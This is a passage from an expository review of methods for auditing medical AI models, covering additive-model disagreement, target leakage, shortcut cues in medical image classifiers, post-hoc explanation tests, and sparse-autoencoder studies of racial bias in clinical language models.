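The main objection to reading one model in place of another is that readable models trained on the same data can disagree. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained additive models with several methods on ten data sets, including the pneumonia records and ProPublica's COMPAS data. On COMPAS, a model built by adding the most informative variable at each step had an AUC of 0.745 and showed almost no effect of race, while a model built from smooth curves called splines had an AUC of 0.743 and showed a strong effect.

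They also tested how well each method recovers graphs that are already known. They kept the real patients' variables but generated artificial outcomes from an additive model, then compared the fitted graphs with the true ones. They did this with five different generating models and took each method's worst result, on a scale where 0 is the worst method in the comparison and 100 the best. These are the results for pneumonia:

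| Method | AUC on the real outcomes | Worst recovery of known graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Flat steps (fused lasso) | 0.853 | 64 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost, one variable per tree) | 0.850 | 60 |
| Boosted trees that take each variable in turn | 0.853 | 40 |
| Splines | 0.852 | 4 |
| Boosted trees that pick the best variable each time | 0.847 | 0 |

The AUCs are too close to distinguish the methods, but the recovery scores differ widely. An auditor who chose splines for their accuracy could therefore have ended up with some of the least faithful graphs. The recovery scale is relative, so a score of 0 does not mean that every graph was wrong.

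A readable model can miss a dangerous pattern that the opaque model has learned, or show one that the opaque model lacks. In a set of intensive-care records, the tree-based methods found that risk dips at systolic blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think these are thresholds at which doctors treat patients more aggressively, which would make the dips another case of confounding by treatment. Splines smoothed the dips away. But when the researchers generated outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based methods still drew jumps near 175 and 225.

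The objection most weakens the original inference, which uses one model's graphs as evidence about another model fitted separately to the same outcomes. It matters less for a mimic model, which is fitted to the other model's scores. In the 2018 experiments, Tan and colleagues fitted mimic models with both trees and splines, and the graphs were nearly the same. A likely reason is that a network always gives the same patient the same score, whereas one patient may live while a similar one dies, so scores leave less noise for each method to smooth in its own way. The objection still partly applies to distill-and-compare, because its outcome model is fitted to real outcomes. With a different fitting method, the racial gap in the COMPAS audit might have been larger or smaller.

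### The 2026 leakage audit

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compares a glass-box model with nine others on a much larger data set. The models used 442,067 answers to a United States health survey to predict whether a person had ever had a heart attack. Two of them were tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on many tables. They read the survey records as context and make predictions without further training.

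Earlier studies of this survey had reported AUCs near 0.89, and all ten models reached that level when given all 39 variables. But two of the variables were a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, and people often get these because of a heart attack. Predicting an outcome from its own consequences is called target leakage. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed the two variables, every model's AUC dropped by about 0.05, to 0.843 for the glass-box model and between 0.8395 and 0.844 for the others.

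The uniform loss showed that ten very different models had all exploited the same fault in the data. This is some of the best evidence for inferring from the rule learner that an opaque model trained on the same data has learned the same pattern, at least when the pattern is strong. The glass-box model and an opaque tree model also shared a harmful pattern. At a single screening threshold, the glass-box model detected 89.0 percent of men's heart attacks but only 75.4 percent of women's, and the opaque model had almost the same gap.

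Models with equal AUCs can still disagree. A model with an AUC of 0.843 puts about 16 percent of pairs in the wrong order, so two such models could disagree on as many as 31 percent. The glass-box model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.99 with those of the tree models, but only 0.83 with those of the foundation models. It seems that someone who read the glass-box graphs would learn a lot about the tree models and much less about the foundation models.

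I doubt that the 0.83 correlation shows that the foundation models order people differently. Bin Tareaf and colleagues trained the glass-box and tree models with extra weight on the rare heart-attack cases, which inflates predicted risks, but used the foundation models without it. With this weighting, true risks of 1 and 5 percent become about 14 and 47 percent, while 20 and 40 percent become about 81 and 92 percent. The order stays the same but the spacing changes, and that alone lowers an ordinary correlation. In a rough calculation with a bell-shaped spread of log-odds, chosen to give about the right average risk and AUC, a model has a correlation of about 0.82 with a reweighted copy that ranks everyone identically. The researchers do not state which type of correlation they used. Comparing ranks would show whether the foundation models order people differently.

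The 0.99 correlation also doesn't prove that the models agree on the small groups of patients that matter to an auditor looking for another rule like the asthma one. Age and general health dominate a correlation over a whole population, so the models could treat a small group very differently and hardly change it.

A post-hoc explanation is also an unsafe substitute for reading the model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied LIME to the glass-box model, whose most important variables they could calculate exactly. LIME's top ten included only about six of the true top ten, and more computation did not improve the overlap.

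### Inputs without names

The researchers found the leak by sorting the variables before they fitted any model, so they did not need to read a graph. They could sort them because names like "had angina" and "chest scan" have a medical meaning. Mimic models also depend on meaningful names. As *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) points out, a distilled model still takes the original data as its input, so its graphs are only as meaningful as the original variables. *Risk factor identification for incident heart failure using neural network distillation* (2021) could distil a deep model of medical records into parts with a coefficient for each disease because the records already listed diseases separately.

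An additive model of a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel X-ray would have a million graphs, each showing how risk changes with the brightness of one pixel. Each graph would be readable but meaningless to a doctor. An additive model of text would be a little better because words have meanings, but the word "asthma" would change the predicted risk by the same amount in "history of asthma" and "no history of asthma."

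To use the method on text or images, someone would first have to turn each example into a list of named concepts. People could label the examples by hand, but any cue they didn't think to label would have no graph. They could instead name the latents of a sparse autoencoder, but an auditor would have to check each name before reading its graph, which the doctors looking at "asthma" didn't have to do.

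## Medical image classifiers and cues nobody named in advance

An auditor of an image classifier has to find out what the model responds to before anyone can judge whether that response is safe. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

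### Recognising the hospital

The network did better on the two hospitals pooled than on either one alone, where its AUC was 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH), because 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2 percent at the NIH. The pooled AUC is calculated from pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without. In roughly 73 percent of these pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. Anyone who can tell the two hospitals apart can rank all of those pairs correctly without looking at the lungs. In another 25 percent, both patients came from the same hospital, and guessing gets half of those right, for a total of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for ranking by hospital alone.

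A network trained to tell the two institutions' X-rays apart correctly identified more than 99.9 percent of those from each. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have helped much, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image each identified its origin with at least 95 percent certainty. Within Mount Sinai, a network also separated ward patients from emergency patients without error in 6,254 images. The researchers learned why only when they went through the images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were in an inverted colour scheme.

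To test whether networks use such differences, the team assembled groups of 20,000 patients in which 5 percent had pneumonia overall. When Mount Sinai and the NIH had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on images from those two institutions and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the two institutions and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana.

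Early COVID-19 classifiers were a more extreme case, because many learned from positive and negative X-rays that came from different collections. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks the same way and found that the networks lost half of their predictive performance on outside data. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and the effect was larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

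Testing at a new hospital does not catch every shortcut, because some shortcuts work everywhere. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, with a chest drain that shows up clearly on an X-ray. A network that detects drains could score well at many hospitals and still miss an emergency patient who has not been treated yet. Similarly, *CAMEO* (2026) points out that clinicians place rulers beside skin lesions that worry them, so a ruler in a photograph partly reflects the clinician's suspicion. Both cues resemble the asthma pattern because the data mix the disease with the medical response to it.

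### Changing the picture until the diagnosis changes

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, developed a way to find such cues without listing them first. (The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).) They audited five classifiers on the task of telling melanoma from harmless lesions that look like it:

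- DeepDerm, a reproduction of an academic classifier known for matching dermatologists.
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic classifier with a later version approved for use in Europe.
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), two smartphone apps.
- A smaller version of the model that won a 2020 melanoma competition.

The four-step audit used ordinary clinical photographs and dermoscopic images, which doctors take through an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers.

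1. Train a generator for each classifier and each type of image, ten in all. The generator G takes a photograph x and a target score c and returns an altered photograph. If f is the classifier, training pushes the generator towards f(G(x, c)) ≈ c, so that the altered picture gets the target score, and towards G(G(x, c), f(x)) ≈ x, so that the original can be recovered from it. A further network penalises pictures that look artificial.
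2. Make two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier calls benign and one that it calls malignant.
3. Discard pairs that fail to change the verdict or that contain visible defects. This left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 clinical ones, each with a pair for every classifier.
4. Show the pairs to two dermatologists in random order, without telling them which version the classifier considered malignant. They choose the picture that looks more like melanoma, then describe every difference they see.

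An earlier version of the technique could also change features that did not affect the score. DeGrave and colleagues altered the training to prevent this, so that a difference between the two pictures would be evidence that the classifier responds to it.

The doctors in the pneumonia study judged a rule about a variable that already had a name, whereas the dermatologists also had to supply the names. They started by typing whatever they noticed. After 100 pairs each, the team merged phrases such as "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent" into a menu, which still allowed new entries. Nobody could compare the cues with the medical literature until this was done. At about half an hour per twenty pairs, the 960 pairs would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a similar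 combination of generated images and expert review at Google.

### Sound and unsound cues

These are some of the cues the dermatologists found:

| Cue | Effect on the classifiers | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except in ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Sound |
| Irregular pigment network | Used by DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermoscopic images | Sound |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards melanoma | Sound |
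| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Direction depends on the classifier | Doubtful: may reflect age or sun exposure |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images | Doubtful: may reflect the part of the body |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Direction depends on the classifier | Almost certainly unsound: lighting or colour balance |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards melanoma on clinical photographs | Unsound: skin tone, lighting or both |

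ModelDerm's reversed response to dark lesions occurred on a type of image it had never been trained on. The effect in the last row is more worrying for patients because it could mean that the classifiers call more lesions malignant on dark skin. This effect was strongest in the competition model, which was trained only on images of light skin. However, the generator changes skin tone and lighting together, so the audit could not separate their effects.

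DeGrave and colleagues checked the pink cue directly by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images. DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as the dermatologists' comparisons had implied. The largest change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team could not check most other cues this way because no tool could reliably add, say, an irregular pigment network without changing anything else.

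The audit restored some of the conditions that had made the asthma rule easy to catch. It put names to the cues, and dermatologists could recognise that a camera's colour balance is not evidence of cancer. For Scanoma, the team also extracted the network from the app's installation file, so they examined the version on users' phones. But ModelDerm's developers would not release the later version, and other developers refused to share their models at all.

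The audit covered much less than a set of graphs does. It could not find a cue that appears in none of the 192 photographs, or a difference that the dermatologists failed to see or had no words for. The number of times they mentioned a cue also doesn't measure how strongly it affects the score. The audit didn't repair the networks either, because none of them has a term for pinkness that an editor could set to zero.

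### Looking for an unknown fault

Nobody knows how many cues the dermatology audit missed, because there is no complete list to check it against. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made such a list by planting the cues themselves. They took hand X-rays, which doctors use to estimate bone age, and added a hospital tag to the images of children before puberty. In other versions, they added stripes or blurred the background. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

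To verify that the networks had learned the shortcut, they then added the artefact to images that a network had assigned to other classes and counted how many the network reassigned to the class linked with the artefact. They called a network faulty if it reassigned more than 85 percent of the images, and sound if it reassigned fewer than 10 percent for every artefact.

They tested three types of post-hoc explanation. Heat maps mark the pixels that influenced a prediction. A method called TCAV measures how much the prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with examples. The third type ranks training images by their influence on the prediction.

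Heat maps worked fairly well for a user who already suspected that a network relied on the hospital tag. On tagged hand X-rays, the maps of faulty networks scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. But the maps of sound networks also scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 on the dog photographs. A bright spot over a hospital tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag.

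No method reliably detected the blur. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes without raising false alarms on sound networks, but it missed the blur even when the researchers specified blur as the concept to test. TCAV is also of little use for finding an unknown artefact, because someone has to think of the concept first.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating of the faulty classifier was 4 without an explanation. Among people who hadn't been warned about possible artefacts, it was 3 with each type of explanation. Among those who had been warned, only TCAV brought it down to 2. So the explanations made unwarned users more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. Doctors might do better with X-rays, since they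 know what a normal image looks like, but they would probably miss a slight blur too.

A diagnostic model could realistically learn to rely on blur. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection, differed in sharpness and contrast, while three collections curated by medical professionals had no such difference. This approach tests the data for a suspected cue before anyone trains a diagnostic model, much as sorting the variables revealed the leak in the heart-attack study.

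### Signal that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to how Adebayo and colleagues had measured success. One of the original measures compares heat maps from faulty and sound networks on images without the artefact, and a high similarity is supposed to mean that a user would notice nothing. In a simple test, they found that ideal heat maps scored 0.991 on this measure and pure noise scored 0.996, so it barely separates perfect explanations from useless ones and cannot settle whether explanations help.

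They replaced the human user with a classifier. For each artefact they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on pictures of simple shapes. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each type, then had to decide from a single explanation whether a network among the remaining 60 was faulty. Guessing would be right half the time. These are the shares it got right:

| Explanation | Small square | Stripe | Noise over the whole image |
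|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| Influential training images | 89% | 88% | 80% |
| Extracted concepts | 72% | 71% | 74% |

Heat maps and influential images carried a signal even when the picture did not contain the artefact. The classifier was right on 84 to 94 percent of artefact-free pictures from the class linked with the artefact.

This answers the claim that post-hoc explanations contain no information about unknown faults, but it does not give an auditor a way to use that information. The classifier had learned from 70 networks with the fault it was looking for, whereas the auditor of a hospital's X-ray model has one network and no examples of its unknown fault. A detector trained on many different artefacts and tested on new ones would match the auditor's problem more closely.

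Newer methods come with stricter tests of this type. *ICON decomposition* (2026) plants an artificial cue in skin-cancer images at nine strengths to test whether the estimated reliance on the cue grows with the actual reliance. It also applies the method to a network trained without the cue, using test images in which the correlation between cue and melanoma rises from 0.30 to 0.94. Any shortcut reported for that network is a false positive caused by the correlation in the test images.

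### Dictionaries and machine readers

Since 2025, researchers have had better tools for the two main steps of the dermatology audit, changing images and naming cues. Realistic editing is now much easier. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell altered retinal images from real ones. *RoentMod* (2025) edits real chest X-rays to test diagnostic models, and its results suggest that leading models trained on several diseases at once may use shortcuts. Tools for finding cues now also work on models that handle both images and text. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) identified blue and purple marks on the skin as a cue for models judging lesions. The researchers checked this by painting such dots onto plain skin.

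Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders, which need no labels, to radiology. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16,384 latents on MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts radiology reports. The language model GPT-4o wrote a description of nearly every latent from 50 examples. The researchers then tested each description on up to 200 other examples to see how well it predicted when the latent would be active.

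Only 288 descriptions (1.8 percent) scored above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 46 percent scored below 0.5, the level of random guessing. One of the clearest latents responded to the placement or removal of chest tubes, a cue an auditor would want to know about. But the researchers gave GPT-4o only text, not the X-rays, because they doubted its ability to read them. A latent for a scanner's contrast or a token in the corner would probably have been left without a usable description. When the researchers steered the model with the clearest latents, some interventions changed the intended part of the report, while others changed something else or nothing.

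Even a correctly identified part of a network may not matter to the diagnosis. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found an attention head (a component that selects which parts of an image to draw on) that focused on text in the corner of 123 of 200 chest X-rays. When they painted over the text, the head focused more on the lungs in those images. When they disabled the head in a network trained to diagnose chest X-rays, the diagnosis changed for 4.9 percent of the images where the head had focused on text and 5.2 percent of the others. Disabling three such heads changed the diagnosis for 9.8 and 11.7 percent, respectively.

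Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network must carry the same information. It is just as possible that the diagnoses never depended on the text. The painting experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured where the head attended, not whether the diagnosis changed. The marker swaps on the COVID-19 X-rays were simpler, but they did show an effect on the diagnosis.

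In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) went on to repair a shortcut. They trained a classifier for pneumothorax on 1,152 X-rays in which every patient with the condition had a chest drain and no other patient did. The classifier was a linear readout on top of a fixed image network. The researchers kept the 120 latents, out of 12,288 from a sparse autoencoder, that best separated the two groups of patients. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 then described what each latent highlighted and scored how likely it was to be a spurious cue, without being told which images contained drains. It gave high scores to latents for drains, heart monitor leads, text printed on the image and image borders.

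The researchers used the 38 latents with the highest scores to estimate which directions in the activations carried the shortcut, then retrained the readout with a penalty for relying on those directions. The image network still represented the drain. They divided patients into four groups by whether they had the condition and whether they had a drain, and measured success by accuracy in the group with the lowest accuracy. The original classifier reached 33.3 percent, and one trained on data balanced between the groups reached 56.0 percent. Several versions of the repair matched or exceeded the balanced classifier.

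This comes closer to local repair than anything in the dermatology audit, and a language model did the naming and judging that had taken two dermatologists many hours. But 56 percent is still poor for a diagnosis, and each group in the test had only 25 patients. The selection of 120 latents also favours strong shortcuts, so a cue that affects few patients could be dropped before it reaches Claude. Two steps of the procedure still required the researchers to know about the drains in advance. They estimated the directions from 600 images, half with drains and half without, and tuned the repair on a validation set grouped the same way.

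## A race feature inside language models that read clinical notes

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) searched two language models for signs that a patient's race affects the models' answers. A language model takes the text of a note as input, so it has no race variable that an auditor could plot. Only 4.3 percent of the notes in this study state the patient's race.

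The models were the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, a small open model from Google. The notes were hospital discharge summaries for adults who had reported that they were Black or white. The search had three steps:

1. Run each summary through the model, and pass the activations of a middle layer through a ready-made sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 latents.
2. For each latent, keep the highest value it reaches anywhere in the summary.
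3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts race from those values, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and pick the latent with the largest weight.

In both models, the top latent responded to the term "African-American". By itself, it predicted whether a patient was Black, with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

These figures don't establish that the latent picks up indirect hints of race, even though few summaries state race explicitly. About one patient in ten was Black in nursing notes from the same database. If that was also true here, and every explicit mention concerned a Black patient, a latent that fired only on explicit mentions would flag 43 percent of Black patients and reach an AUC of 0.715.

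The passages that activated the latent most strongly are better evidence. Some mentioned conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as preterm labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy. Others mentioned incarceration, gunshot wounds, an altercation with the police and cocaine use. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar latent in gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model from OpenAI. The dictionaries existed before the study, so the hospital's notes helped select the latent but did not create these links.

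### The same latent under two names

As with the radiology dictionary, an auditor of the Gemma models would start from labels that a language model wrote. Neuronpedia, a public website, has such labels, based on general text. When Ahsan and Wallace looked at the latents that fired most often on discharge summaries, several labels made no sense. They had Llama-3.1-70B, another language model, write new labels from ten clinical passages that activated each latent most strongly and ten that did not activate it:

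| Label from general text | Label from clinical notes |
|---|---|
| Vehicle maintenance and repairs | Medical procedures or replacements, often of valves or other devices |
| Highway development and improvements | Vascular access, dialysis or blood flow |
| Items and services that require stock management | Scheduling, communication and discharge of patients |

The first latent fires on text about replacing a part, such as a disk drive or a heart valve. The second fires on words such as "bypass". Both old labels may have been accurate for the text they were based on, but an auditor who searched the directory for cardiac surgery would have missed both latents. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) likewise recommends writing labels from the researcher's own data.

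New labels can be wrong too. One of the larger model's latents was labeled "the patient being of Russian ethnicity or speaking Russian", but Ahsan and Wallace checked by hand and found that the latent responds to any ethnicity. *DECODE* (2026) describes a fault that is even harder to notice. One latent fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. Each label fit its own examples, and the arbitrary boundary became visible only when an expert compared the two latents.

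A latent's label also doesn't show where it will fail. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian to test latents whose labels described a topic or meaning. The latents failed to fire on the Serbian translation up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase. Failures were also up to 1.35 times as common in Serbian Cyrillic as in the same words in Latin script. Clinical notes differ from ordinary prose too, with their abbreviations and clipped sentences, so a latent for some danger could fail to fire when a nurse describes it in shorthand.

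An auditor also cannot save time by reading only the labels with the best scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that, on several measures, the ten or twenty top-scoring latents in two random samples of text from the same collection overlapped about as much as they would by chance.

A more thorough remedy is to train the dictionary on medical text. Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, did this with hospital notes and a model that assigns billing codes. The model had seemed to base a code for wound infection on the word "and", but their dictionary showed that the activation at "and" also carried a meaning they describe as failure of wound healing. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries for the same Gemma-2 models on 195,000 medical questions and answers. These explained about 15 to 20 percent more of the variance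 in activations than the general dictionaries did, and had latents for concepts as specific as infectious mononucleosis. But most of the questions came from medical exams, which may rarely mention prison or the police, so a dictionary trained on them could lack the associations that made the race latent alarming.

### Making the patient "more Black"

To test whether the race latent affects answers, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The models had to write the patient's race first, then "Yes" or "No", then their reasoning. The researchers then repeated the test while steering the model with the latent:

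z′ᵣ = zᵣ + α · z_max

Here zᵣ is the value of the race latent, z_max is the highest value of any latent on that input, and α sets the strength. The other latents keep their values.

With steering, the smaller model described every patient as Black, and the larger one described 78 percent of them as Black. The share of "Yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Steering with latents for white patients instead led the smaller model to call 80 percent of patients white and the larger one to call all of them white, but the share of "Yes" answers fell by only 1 point in the smaller model and rose by only 9 in the larger one.

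None of the written reasoning mentioned race as a factor. In one example, the answer changed from "No" to "Yes", and the model justified the new answer with the patient's stress, anxiety and medication. The models wrote their reasoning after the answer, so it could only be a justification. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found the same problem in hiring. The models they tested favoured Black over white candidates by up to 12 percentage points in some settings, and gave neutral-sounding reasons even when they wrote their reasoning before their answer.

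The experiment is good evidence that this latent can affect the models' judgements about violence. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, for three reasons.

- Ahsan and Wallace chose α on 100 other summaries by looking for a high share of "Yes" answers without a loss of fluency. They therefore tuned the steering towards the effect they went on to measure.
- The white latents are not an exact match. In the middle layers, every candidate also fired on phrases such as "white blood cell", so the researchers took latents from later layers, where the model has less computation left in which to change its answer.
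- The latent also responds to gunshot wounds and prison. Strengthening it may therefore suggest a violent history as well as a race, and some of the increase could come from that.

Nobody strengthens a latent in ordinary use. The study came closest to ordinary use in a set of tasks where the researchers wrote "African-American" or "white" into the same patient's note and compared the answers. The gap in log-odds of "Yes" was 0.15 for cocaine abuse, 0.18 for high blood pressure in pregnancy and 0.51 for uterine fibroids. If a model gave a white patient a 50 percent chance of being at risk, these gaps would raise the chance for an otherwise identical Black patient to 54, 54 and 62 percent. These increases matter, but they are much smaller than 80 percentage points, although the comparison is rough because the questions were different.

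Leaving race out of the note would not solve the problem, because a language model in a hospital would still receive clues to it from the rest of the text. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, removed explicit mentions of race from nursing notes at two hospitals and trained models to predict it from what remained. The best reached AUCs of 0.83 and 0.78, while 42 physicians could not accurately identify race from the redacted notes. Some clues were medical, such as sickle cell anaemia. Others came from how staff wrote, with "difficult" pointing towards a Black patient at one hospital and "demanding" at the other.

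A researcher could reverse the steering experiment by setting the race latent to zero on unedited notes and counting how many belligerence predictions change. This would show how much the latent affects the model's answers at its natural strength.

### Removing the latent

Ahsan and Wallace did set the latent to zero in other tasks. They first asked the models to invent 500 patients with each condition and counted how many were Black. For comparison, they also tried instructing the models to avoid stereotypes.

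| Condition | No change | Instruction | Latent removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the latent worked better than the instruction each time, but the researchers had chosen conditions on which the latent fires strongly, which favours this method. A lower share of Black patients is also not necessarily more accurate, because fibroids are more common among Black women. Other models show the distortion too. *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* (Xing and Gouliev, 2026) compared invented patients from five widely used models with American disease statistics, and all five models got the racial distribution wrong.

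The results were much weaker when the models judged a real patient's notes. Here the researchers removed every latent whose clinical label concerned race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The racial gap for fibroids fell only from 0.51 to about 0.46, so the Black patient in the example above would still be at 61 percent. The gap for high blood pressure fell by 0.03, and the other three gaps did not change. Removing race latents from five layers at once hardly helped. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap significantly in four of the five tests, though for cocaine abuse it overcorrected and made "Yes" more likely for white patients.

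One likely reason is that race is spread over more of the network than these latents cover. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, copied activations from the sentence "The patient is Male" into a model while it was generating a fictional patient. Amplifying these activations in one layer made every patient male. Race was harder to change, and copying across several neighbouring layers worked better than using one. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found that models also differ in how they represent race. They asked three models to guess race from indirect clues in clinical notes, such as a patient's language. Llama-3.1-8B classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian, while Mistral-7B's most common error was to classify white patients as Black. An auditor would therefore have to map race separately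 in each model.

Ahsan and Wallace raise another possibility, that race is entangled with clinical concepts. If part of the racial signal lies in a latent for high blood pressure, deleting that latent would also remove information the model needs for its diagnosis.

Editing activations can still reduce bias. Karvonen and Marks computed a direction for race from the average difference between two groups of examples, and moved activations to a neutral point along it. Racial and gender gaps in their hiring tests fell below 2.5 percentage points. This worked on résumés, although they had estimated the directions from artificial examples. It did not use a sparse autoencoder, and whether it would work on clinical notes is an open question. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) found that race representations were specific to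 the decision task, which is a reason for caution. (Steering has also had limited success as a way to repair models that miss emergencies.)

### Finding concepts and using them

Finding associations but failing to remove them fits a wider pattern. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones, an argument they first published in 2025. A concept is known if the user names it at the start, as in "does this text mention dogs?", and unknown if the user wants the tool to supply it, as in "what makes people click on a headline?"

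Much of the evidence about known concepts comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025). They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and trained two kinds of probe. One kind applied five standard methods to the model's activations, and the other used the latents of a sparse autoencoder. For each task they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from the standard methods alone and then with the latent-based probes added. With those probes added, they picked one in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new data fell slightly. The latents did not help when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

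They also did worse when the text changed. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French.

Peng and colleagues attribute such results to reconstruction error, which leaves a probe trained on latents with less information than one trained on the original activations. Researchers also have good alternatives to latents for acting on a known concept, including just asking the model, but few for finding concepts that nobody had thought of. Errors also matter less in discovery, because once a researcher has found a concept through a latent, they can label data for that concept and test it without the latent.

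The race study mostly supports this view. Race was a known concept, but the researchers found the links to prison and gunshot wounds by examining the latent, without having to specify them in advance. An auditor could now test the prison link by adding a mention of prison to a note and checking whether the model's predictions change. The steering result fits less well, since race was already known and the latent inserted it reliably.

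One reason to doubt that sparse autoencoders are good at discovery is that simpler methods can sometimes find the same things. Kantamneni and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder latent to discover that AI-written texts in one data set tended to end in a full stop and human ones in a space. An ordinary probe, run over a large collection of text, also pointed to punctuation.

Second, a convincing label is weak evidence that the dictionary has found something real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries while holding parts of them at or near random values. The labels of these dictionaries scored 0.87 for accuracy, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and scores for probing and editing were also close. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four standard designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent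 of the features, almost all among the most frequent. A dictionary is therefore likely to miss a harmful association that affects few patients. The race latent has better support than a label score, because steering with it changed the models' answers.

### One latent and one graph

Using the race latent to make a patient "more Black" makes the model predict belligerence. A doctor could recognise this problem as easily as the one with the asthma rule, and nobody needs to understand neural networks to object to it.

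But the name of the race latent is open to dispute, unlike the meaning of "asthma" in the pneumonia model. Ahsan and Wallace label the latent "African-American" ethnicity in the smaller model and add "and medical conditions" in the larger one. It could also be described as a latent for whatever writers tend to mention alongside Black Americans. In that case, the steering experiment added hints of crime and drugs as well as changing a patient's race, whereas under the first label it changed only race. Checking how strongly the latent fires on notes about white patients who have been in prison would help to decide between these interpretations.

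An editor who deletes the asthma term also knows in advance how each prediction will change, but the effect of deleting the race latent depends on how the later layers use it. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had to rerun each task to measure that effect. They found that the deletion removed many of the Black patients the model invented but barely changed its judgements about real ones.

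## Trying to correct missed emergencies in language models used for triage

An editor can redraw the asthma term of the pneumonia model in a minute. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) attempted a comparable repair on language models used for triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care). They used 400 short cases, 144 of which physicians judged to contain a hazard.

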